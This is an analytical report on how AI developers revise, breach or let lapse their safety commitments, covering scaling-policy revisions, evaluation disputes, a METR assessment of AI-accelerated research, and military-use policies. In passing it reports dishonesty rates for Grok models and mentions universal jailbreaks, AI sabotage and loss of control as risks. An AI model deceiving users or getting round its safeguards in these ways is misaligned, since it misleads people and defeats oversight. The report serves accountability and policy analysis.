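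Later models came close to the limit. Gallagher reports a score of 49% for Grok 4.1 Thinking. Grok 4 Fast had a dishonesty rate of 47% when it reasoned before answering and 63% when it didn't, according to Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page for customers of its cloud service. The quoted sentence doesn't specify a setting, so it's unclear whether Grok 4 Fast passed. A numerical limit leaves less room for argument than a phrase like "sufficiently minimise", but the company still has to specify which version of the model it will test and how.

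### Which model Google tested: Deep Think

Outsiders know most of the relevant facts about GPT-5.3-Codex but disagree about what the text of OpenAI's commitment means. The text of Google's commitment is fairly clear, but outsiders don't know what Google did before it released Deep Think.

Deep Think is a mode of Google's Gemini models for hard reasoning problems. On 12 February 2026 Google released an update that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its scaling policy, Google commits to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". A gain of more than fifty percentage points is hard to see as anything but a material increase in performance, even though ARC-AGI-2 doesn't measure danger and a model can sometimes gain a lot on a reasoning test just by spending longer on each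 problem.

Gallagher and colleagues at the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Those were from the previous autumn (Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* is dated November 2025). When asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had "conducted additional safety evaluations" confirming that the model was safe to launch.

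A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which describes the model as the next iteration in the Gemini 3 series (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, 2026). *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* (Swagath, 2026) described the upgraded Deep Think as the new model's technical foundation. This fits the Midas Project's suspicion that Deep Think had been running on an unannounced model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of the older one. It doesn't prove the suspicion, since Google could have used what it learned from Deep Think to build 3.1 Pro.

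Whether Google broke its commitment depends less on the name of the underlying model than on the additional evaluations. The rule, as Gallagher quotes it, is about carrying out evaluations, though she had asked about publishing them. If Google ran adequate tests on the updated system before 12 February, it kept the rule, even if first pointing to the old ones misled the public. If it ran them afterwards, or tested only for minor problems, it broke the rule. Google could settle the question by publishing the dates and scope of the tests.

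### Promises left to lapse, and promises taken off a website

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. The company said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to this problem over the next four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported the same month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to 20%.

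OpenAI replied that it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI didn't announce that it was withdrawing the pledge.

A breach of OpenAI's pledge is hard to prove, though most people would call it a broken promise. The four years don't end until July 2027. "Secured to date" fixes the amount at 20% of what OpenAI had in 2023, which is a small share of what it has now, so the company could in principle still deliver all of it. OpenAI also didn't say whether it meant 20% each year or 20% in total, or whether safety research by other teams would count. The test for a lapse is more useful here. The team that was to receive the computing power no longer exists, nobody is publicly responsible for the pledge, and OpenAI hasn't published how much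 computing power it used, so outsiders can reasonably treat the pledge as lapsed. OpenAI could rebut this by publishing how much it has used on the problem since 2023.

Anthropic's case from early 2025 is almost the reverse. The Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had deleted its 2023 commitments to the Biden administration from its website. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported the deletion and the response of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who said the company still intended to honour the commitments.

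If Clark was right, Anthropic's obligations stayed the same after it took the page down. The company had made its pledges to the government and the public, and the White House had published the text, so the pledges never depended on a page on Anthropic's site. The deletion by itself is therefore neither a breach nor a lapse. To find out whether Anthropic still keeps the pledges, someone has to check its conduct against the original list, as Wang and colleagues did for all the signatories.

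The removal still weakened accountability, because people are less likely to hold a company to a promise they can't find, and the company can later drop the promise with less risk of anyone noticing. On its *Voluntary Commitments* page, Anthropic now matches its practices to the pledges behind them, including the Seoul commitments and a code of conduct from the G7 governments. This makes the pledges easier to check than a bare list would.

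### Parallel documents: the Frontier Compliance Framework

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 just before the law took effect. The framework is thinner than the company's voluntary scaling policy and exists alongside it. Gallagher sees this as the most safety-conscious company treating a binding law "as an exercise in minimizing its commitments".

Anthropic said openly in its announcement that the new compliance framework would be used to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements, while the scaling policy would set out what the company considers best practice, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law. It also pointed out that the compliance framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, and that much of the framework grew out of practices the company had followed for years.

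Having two documents has a reasonable defence. A company that put its most ambitious promises into an enforceable text would risk penalties for missing them, while a competitor that promised less would not face that risk. The company's lawyers would probably cut the ambitious parts. A separate voluntary policy lets the company set more ambitious goals than it would in a legal document.

But the arrangement makes it easy to think a company has a legal obligation that it doesn't. In the same announcement, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies can't quietly abandon their safety commitments as models become more capable or competition intensifies. About two months later it dropped its pause commitment, though publicly rather than quietly. A reader of the announcement could easily have assumed that the law protected the commitments Anthropic was best known for, but it protected only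 the ones in the compliance framework.

In May 2026, OpenAI announced a Frontier Governance Framework and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company names that document, not the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under the California law. A complaint like the one about GPT-5.3-Codex would therefore have to start from the new document today.

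OpenAI's governance framework is weaker than its Preparedness Framework in one important way and stronger in others. The Preparedness Framework lists specific safeguards for each level of capability. The governance framework also describes tiers of capability, but it commits OpenAI only to "appropriate" mitigations and to not deploying a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. But its definition of serious harm is much broader. The Preparedness Framework counts harm as severe only if it kills or badly injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The governance framework includes incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in losses. It also covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had left out of the 2025 Preparedness Framework. Finding out whether a second document is a retreat requires comparing the terms one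 by one.

### What outsiders can spot

A deleted web page is easy to catch because anyone with an archived copy can see what was removed. A revision is also easy to catch if the company dates its versions and somebody has kept the old one, although a small deletion is easy to miss in a long policy. A breach of a numerical limit is easy to see if the company publishes the number. xAI published its number, and the Midas Project only had to compare two short passages.

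It takes more work to judge a commitment whose meaning is disputed. In the introduction to its system card, OpenAI wrote that the High rating was "activating the associated safeguards". The note about misalignment safeguards comes much later, on page 29 by Gallagher's count, and readers can understand it only by checking the relevant table in the Preparedness Framework. Close reading isn't always enough. In the case of Deep Think, no public document establishes when Google ran its additional tests or what they covered.

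Lapses are also easy to miss because a company publishes nothing when it stops trying to meet a commitment. The superalignment pledge became news because two well-known people resigned and others talked to a reporter. If the team had shrunk gradually under the same leaders, the public might never have heard about it.

When a company has two parallel documents, both may be public and each can look fine on its own. The reader has to know that both exist, find out which one the state can enforce, and check whether a promise in the better-known one also appears in the other.

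## How the companies' scaling policies were revised

Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since publishing it in September 2023, and five of those revisions came in 2026. The revisions are fairly easy to trace because the company keeps old versions online and lists its changes in a changelog. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, was still the latest in early November, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

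The table sorts the main changes by how they affect what the policy requires. The sorting takes some judgement and sometimes differs from Anthropic's description of the changes.

| Version | Weaker | Stronger | Clearer, or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Full tests at least every six months, previously three; looser safety margins | New threshold for AI research; new internal reports | |
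| 2.1 (March 2025) | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for state weapons programmes | AI research threshold split in two |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Security standard excludes more insiders | | |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | No general pause commitment; strongest safeguards become advice to the industry | Regular public risk reports | AI research threshold back to one level |
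| 3.1 (April 2026) | | | AI research threshold reworded; company remains free to pause |
| 3.2 (April 2026) | | Outside trustees can demand a review | |
| 3.3 (May 2026) | | | Threshold for novel weapons redefined |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Fewer staff must see unredacted reports; AI research threshold harder to meet | Company must disclose that it made redactions | Several reviewers may share a review |

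### Versions 1.0 to 2.2

Version 1.0 sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, based loosely on the US government's biosafety levels. Anthropic classed its models at the time as ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Each level required its own security and deployment measures. Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever it couldn't comply with the measures for the level they had reached. It also promised to manage its finances to support a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the UK government, called the pause commitment perhaps the "most notable aspect" of the policy.

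The pause commitment remained through version 2.2, but by then the company had added steps before it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) allowed the company to use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready. If those measures fell short, Anthropic would withdraw the model or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until the security was in place.

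The promise about finances had disappeared by then. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised only to rehearse a pause and to warn people inside the company that one might happen. The changelog doesn't mention the removal, although Anthropic had promised in version 1.0 to note any updates in the document. A pause is much harder to carry out if the company hasn't budgeted for it, so the removal probably weakened the pause commitment well before Anthropic dropped it.

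With version 2.0, Anthropic also disclosed four ways in which it had, or may have, fallen short of the original policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests didn't use basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one area weren't designed to provide the safety margin that the policy required. It had also changed a test in a way that arguably called for a policy update. Anthropic judged that none of this had created much risk, and that seems right. But in three of the four cases it responded partly by changing the rule. For example, it doubled the interval between tests, saying that the shorter one had led to rushed work.

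In the changelog, Anthropic describes some weakenings of its policy in milder terms. In version 1.0, it promised that even states would be unable to steal the weights of an ASL-3 model "without significant expense". In version 2.2, the ASL-3 standard does not cover state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic. In the changelog entry for version 2.0, Anthropic describes the change to the list of attackers as a clarification.

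In version 2.1, Anthropic dropped another early promise. It had said in 2023 that it would define the tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model, so that it would always know what to look for next. Anthropic admits the change in the policy's changelog and explains that dangerous capabilities don't arrive neatly grouped in levels. But on the web page where it summarises its revisions, the company describes version 2.1 as "minor updates clarifying" the thresholds and doesn't mention the dropped promise.

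Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4, the first model that Anthropic protected under ASL-3. It changed a footnote about which employees the security standard had to guard against. The footnote had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but after the revision it excluded every insider working for a state and every "sophisticated" insider.

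Anthropic counted anyone as "sophisticated" if they had standing access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. The standard no longer covered these people, who were the best placed to steal the weights, though it still covered employees who had no way to access those systems.

Anthropic argued that the main danger at ASL-3 was large numbers of people getting hold of a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets round a model's safeguards, was more likely to cause this than theft, and added that few employees were capable of stealing the weights. The claim about likelihood is plausible, but a single employee who leaked the weights online would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model, and Anthropic couldn't undo a leak the way it could patch a jailbreak. Anthropic published the revision before it released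 the model, so it lowered its standard rather than breaching it. The timing suggests that Anthropic was fitting the standard to what it could achieve by the release date, but doesn't prove it.

### Version 3.0 and the pause commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and got much more press coverage than any earlier revision. The company explained that the old policy had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. It now thought this could backfire, because if Anthropic paused while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace of development and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models.

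Anthropic's new policy has separate columns for what the company plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

For example, version 2.2 required any model that could dramatically accelerate AI research to have at least enough security to stop state-level attackers. Version 3.0 puts security of roughly that standard in the industry column. Anthropic's own column lists research into ambitious new security methods, comprehensive logs of AI development, regular checks of its models' behaviour, and better testing of its safeguards. These measures are useful, but a company could take all of them and still have model weights that a state could steal.

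A conditional pause commitment remains in an appendix. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company promises to delay development and deployment as needed in two situations, both of which involve "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the AI research threshold:

- Anthropic has such a model, or will imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
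- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong case for safety. Anthropic must then match or exceed their precautions.

Anthropic explained the rewrite with a third situation, in which several companies are close together and some of them are careless. The appendix allows a pause in that case but doesn't require one.

Version 3.0 also made the policy stronger in some respects. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the models it has released and some that it uses only internally. It must say when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. If it relies heavily on that comparison to justify going ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body of outside trustees that oversees parts of the policy) must approve the report.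 A new Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for future safeguards, although the company describes these as "not hard commitments".

These additions make it easier to find out how much risk Anthropic is taking, but they do much less to limit that risk, because the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy usually decide whether it is acceptable.

### Whether to judge revisions on their merits

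Karnofsky argues that people should judge a revision on its merits, without assuming that every retreat is a betrayal. He points out that Anthropic could always change the policy and had always warned in its text that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He concedes that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself irrevocably. Another reason he gives is that the old commitment created pressure to declare models below a threshold.

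The argument for revising these policies has some merit. Anthropic wrote the first version of its scaling policy in 2023, when nobody had much experience with such policies, so it probably got some things wrong. If outsiders punish every revision equally, companies will have a reason to keep rules that don't work, or to write vague ones that never need revising.

His point about earlier warnings fits version 2.2 better than version 1.0. In version 1.0, published in 2023, Anthropic said it could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially in "a situation of extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It said it would do so only in consultation with governments. In a footnote, Anthropic rejected the idea that a model could need weaker safeguards because other companies' models were just as dangerous, saying it wanted to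 avoid a "race to the bottom".

By version 2.2 the escape clause was much broader. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent measures and this seriously endangered the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and make a significant effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

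Anthropic doesn't seem to have relied on this clause in February 2026. It wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which it paused while others pressed ahead, "has not yet arisen". It instead removed the commitment in advance, using its general power to revise the policy.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research centre GovAI, judged that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow in practice. It welcomed the Roadmap and Risk Reports but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting. The main risk it identified was that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. It concluded that the net effect would depend on how Anthropic implemented the new policy and how its competitors reacted.

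Critics argue that regulators, customers and prospective employees could reasonably have relied on Anthropic's pause commitment. Anthropic had presented it to a government as the most notable part of its policy, and had told the public at the policy's launch that the system implicitly required it to stop training more powerful models if safety fell behind. A pause commitment also matters most when a company has a lot to lose by pausing, which is usually when competitors are close behind. If a company removes the commitment because competitors might not pause, it removes it for the circumstances in which people wanted the assurance.

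Karnofsky and the critics are partly answering different questions. Version 3.0 might be a better policy than its predecessor, especially if Anthropic would never have gone through with a long pause on its own. But even someone who thinks it is better should now have less trust in Anthropic's other promises that would require sacrifice, including the conditional ones in the new appendix. Anthropic did announce the change openly, which counts in its favour.

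### Competitor clauses at other companies

Other large companies had already made their safeguards depend on what their competitors did. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. In this respect OpenAI's clause was stricter than the escape clause in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which set no such minimum.

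Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 came close to the division that Anthropic adopted a year later. In it, Google described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others did something similar. The next version, in September 2025, was stronger in several places. For example, Google added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale and extended its safety reviews to some internal uses.

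In its Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached a "critical" level of risk. But a model reached that level only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. If a competitor had already released an equally dangerous model, Meta could argue that its own no longer qualified as critical.

Version 3.0 therefore brought Anthropic closer to the rest of the industry. Its retreat was larger mainly because its 2023 policy had demanded more.

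### The smaller revisions of 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July. Version 3.2 was the clearest improvement. Anthropic has to commission a full outside review only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits important information, but version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request a review at any time and required the Trust's approval of the reviewer. However, a review requested by the Trust can be private.

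Version 3.3 made the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons easier to meet in one respect and harder in another. Previously, a model crossed it by significantly helping, for instance, a moderately resourced team of experts to cause damage "far beyond" that of Covid-19. The new threshold counts weapons with consequences comparable to Covid-19, but the model must now be able to replace scarce expertise, so that a well-funded team could do work that would otherwise need one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The only explanation in the changelog entry is that the revision will "better track the threat model of concern", so readers have to compare the two texts to find these changes.

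Before July, Anthropic had to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had ordinary clearance. Version 3.4 requires it to share them with at least 200 employees and give the others a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some information was important to its risk assessment but too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company.

That is a reasonable security concern, and the company had already promised in version 1.0 to restrict sensitive technical information to those who needed it. But the policy also relies on employees to notice if the public version of a report leaves out something important, because that can trigger an outside review. Fewer employees can now check for such omissions. Two hundred is still a lot of potential whistleblowers, although the policy doesn't specify how the company chooses them.

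### The AI research threshold

Five of the eight revisions changed the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The concern is that such a model could help build its successor, which would speed up research further, until capabilities were improving too quickly for anyone to test them properly.

Version 1.0 mentioned autonomous AI research only among its early guesses about ASL-4. Version 2.0 added a threshold for it, and version 2.1 split that into two levels. The lower level, AI R&D-4, applied to a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. It required ASL-3 security and a written case that the company had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level. The higher level, AI R&D-5, applied to a model that could dramatically accelerate progress, and required security against states.

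Anthropic defined "dramatically" with a calculation. It used a measure called effective compute, which counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. From 2018 to 2024, it estimated, the computing power used in training had grown 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms were worth another factor of 2.8, and improvements made after the main training were worth a factor of 3:

4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35

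Two years of progress at that rate would be 35 × 35, or about 1,200, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. The company would treat the threshold as crossed if it "observed or projected" that much growth in one year.

By early 2026, Anthropic's models were approaching the lower level, AI R&D-4. On 10 February, the company said that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached this level, but that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Under the policy at the time, a model counted as having reached the level if Anthropic couldn't rule it out. Two weeks after the announcement, version 3.0 of the policy removed the level.

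Anthropic probably didn't gain much from this, although it looks suspicious. Its strongest models already had ASL-3 security, and the company was publishing reports on its models' sabotage risk that were similar to the written case it would have had to provide. Version 3.0 moved this concern to a separate row of the table, but the wording there is weaker because Anthropic promises only to report the level of risk and says it expects to keep it low.

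In version 3.0, Anthropic set the single threshold at the point where a model could deliver two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, in one year. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities improved twice as fast or merely that researchers became twice as productive, which is a much lower bar. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) settled on the first meaning and set out two ways to cross the threshold. The first is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. The second is for the company to "observe or expect" progress at double the rate it would see without significant help from AI, as long as automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

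Version 3.4 made the second route harder to meet. Suppose progress used to run at a rate of 1, would have slowed to 0.5 by now without AI, and is still running at 1 because of AI. AI has doubled the rate, so the threshold in version 3.1 would be met. Under version 3.4, progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, so it would have to reach 2. Anthropic argued that it wanted to detect runaway self-improvement, and that in such a case the trend might simply continue. That makes sense, but the company also tightened another condition, from requiring that the trend "could lead to" even greater acceleration to requiring that it "seems likely to".

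The words "or expect" make the threshold easier to meet. Without them, the company could wait until it had measured a doubling, and by then the models responsible would already be in use.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold

METR had doubts about Anthropic's assessments from the beginning of the new system. METR (2026) reviewed the February 2026 Risk Report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used AI, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to provide much evidence.

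Anthropic's public August report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

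METR also made its own estimate, for which its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

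The published calculation uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

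METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it's unclear how far the result applies to messier work.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could accelerate other developers. That is a legitimate reason, given what the evidence was about, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

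Doubling the rate of progress requires much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Progress depends on computing power as well as better methods, so Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, estimated that if AI improves only the methods, they must advance perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter about equally, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner, so Cotra put the necessary speed-up at around ten times by now, but stressed that this was very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times, but METR's criticism of the earlier survey is a reason to give that figure little weight.

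Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. METR's figures alone don't establish this, because 1.9 is slightly below 2 and the interval extends well to either side. But the policy doesn't require a measured doubling. Early in November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

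Under version 3.4, if a model meets the threshold, Anthropic must get a full outside review of any Risk Report that covers it and has significant redactions. The conditional commitments in the appendix can also apply, but Anthropic has to delay its work only if it has a clear lead or its competitors are all demonstrably careful. Version 2.2 measured acceleration against a different period, so the same evidence might not have crossed its higher research threshold. If it had, Anthropic would have needed security against state-level attackers before training or deploying the model, unless it invoked the escape clause or revised the policy first.

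## Concessions on military use and funding

Companies have also loosened commitments outside their scaling policies, mainly on military use of their models and on whose money they accept. These changes are harder to follow than Anthropic's revisions to its scaling policy, because companies rarely publish a useful changelog for them and some of the most important terms are in contracts that the public can't read.

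### Four changes to the rules on military use

Between January 2024 and February 2025, four companies made room for military work that their published rules had ruled out or restricted.

| | Earlier rule | Later rule | How it became known |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No weapons development, no "military and warfare" | No harming people, for example by developing or using weapons | A reporter noticed |
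| Anthropic, June 2024 | Same restrictions for all customers | Some governments can negotiate different restrictions | The company published it |
| Meta, November 2024 | No military use or espionage | Same text, with an exception for the US government and its contractors | The company announced it |
| Google, February 2025 | No weapons, no surveillance that violates international norms | No list of banned applications | The company published the new text; reporters noticed what was missing |

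OpenAI was the least open of the four. On 10 January 2024 it rewrote its usage policy, which no longer mentioned the military. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported the deletion two days later. Palazzolo, in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, wrote that it had mostly gone unnoticed until then. OpenAI did log the revision, but in the changelog of its *Usage Policies* (2025) it said only that the update made the policies "clearer" and added guidance on particular services.

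OpenAI told the reporter that a broad principle like "Don't harm others" is easy to remember and apply. In a second email, it said it also wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The second reason was to allow more uses, so describing the change as "clearer" was at best incomplete. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, told The Intercept that the new wording could let OpenAI support military operations as long as it stayed out of weapons development, narrowly defined.

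OpenAI's old ban may not have constrained anyone much. In 2023 the company declined to say whether it would enforce the ban, and there were signs that US military staff were already using custom versions of ChatGPT for paperwork. But the ban was at least worded plainly enough that critics could have compared a later contract with it.

Meta's ban was weak for a different reason. The company gives away the weights of its Llama models, so it usually can't see what people do with them. In November 2024 Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, announced that Llama was available to US agencies working on defence and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Meta kept the ban in its policy but made an exception for these users, which it also extended to close US allies. Clegg argued that America would benefit if its open models, rather than Chinese ones, became the world standard.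 A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's military had built a tool on an older Llama model despite the ban.

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published AI Principles that named four kinds of application it would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". It said at the time that it would keep working with the military in areas like cybersecurity and training, and that its list of excluded applications might evolve.

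Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. It now promises human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". In a blog post that day, two of its executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security. They did not mention the removal, but the Washington Post and Bloomberg quickly reported it. The new principles could still rule out some of the same work, since international law restricts both weapons and surveillance. But a contract is much easier to check against a ban on weapons than against widely accepted principles.

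Anthropic kept its usage restrictions but gave itself room to adjust them for some government customers. The *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect that June, forbade customers from designing weapons or using Claude models for "battlefield management". It also allowed Anthropic to sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that tailored the restrictions to the customer's mission and legal powers, as long as Anthropic judged the safeguards adequate. The current version contains the same sentence about these contracts.

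Later that month Anthropic explained that selected agencies could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, such as spotting covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. The restrictions on weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations would stay. By February 2026 the work had grown well beyond this, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, listed operational planning and cyber operations among the Defense Department's uses of Claude.

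The growth of this exception may be the most important of the military concessions and the hardest to trace. Anthropic probably didn't breach its usage policy, because the clause leaves the decision to the company. But Anthropic hasn't published the contracts, so outsiders can't tell when the exception grew or whether it still keeps every restriction that the company said in 2024 would remain.

In the other three cases, OpenAI and Google revised their rules downward and Meta granted a waiver. These changes weren't breaches either, because each company had written its own rule and none had promised to keep it permanently.

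### The Pentagon contracts

None of the four companies that signed agreements with the Pentagon in 2025 (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI) had promised to refuse its money. The contracts may have disappointed people who remembered OpenAI's old policy or Google's old principles, but they did not violate any commitment still in force.

Anthropic went further than the others at first. It was the first AI lab to integrate its models into work on classified networks, with help from the software company Palantir, according to the Internet Governance Project, a policy research group. Amodei's reason was that democracies need to defend themselves. Fortune (2026) reported that he told CBS News the company had been "very lean forward" because of adversaries like China and Russia.

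The Pentagon later pressed its suppliers to accept "all lawful purposes" as the only limit on use. OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to loosen their safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified systems, according to Scientific American. Anthropic would not give up its two red lines, and in February 2026 the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using its products.

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified systems within hours. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* lists three red lines, one more than Anthropic has: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. Yet the contract language OpenAI published begins by letting the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had refused.

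How far those red lines bind the Pentagon depends on the rest of the wording. If a contract forbids only surveillance that is already illegal, it adds little to the law. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argued that OpenAI's claim to have ruled out domestic mass surveillance appeared "misleading at best". OpenAI replied to this kind of criticism by pointing to safeguards outside the contract's list of permitted uses: it runs the models on its own cloud systems, controls its safety filters and involves staff with security clearances. These could matter more than the wording, but The Intercept (2026) pointed out that the public cannot verify that they work as described.

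OpenAI has since argued, in its principles for national security partnerships, that accountable democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI. This is a reasonable objection to letting a company's executives set military policy. It is less persuasive where the law is out of date, because a company that defers to the law then permits uses that legislators never considered.

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with Google, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which had bought xAI earlier that year. NewsTimes' *Use of AI for Iran school bombing doesn't violate Anthropic's 'red lines'* (2026) mentions the deals. Anthropic, which was not on the list, was suing over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. By June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026), a federal judge in California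 had blocked the effort to cut ties with the company, but an appeals court in Washington had refused to suspend the blacklisting while the case continued.

By 2026, AI companies had dropped their old general bans on military work or added exceptions, and the argument had moved to a few specific uses.

### What Anthropic's two red lines forbid

Anthropic refuses to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. These red lines cover much less than its *Usage Policy*, which currently forbids ordinary customers from developing or operating software for weapons "targeting, fire control, or engagement", and still forbids battlefield management. A government contract can lift restrictions like these, but Anthropic has said it won't waive the red lines.

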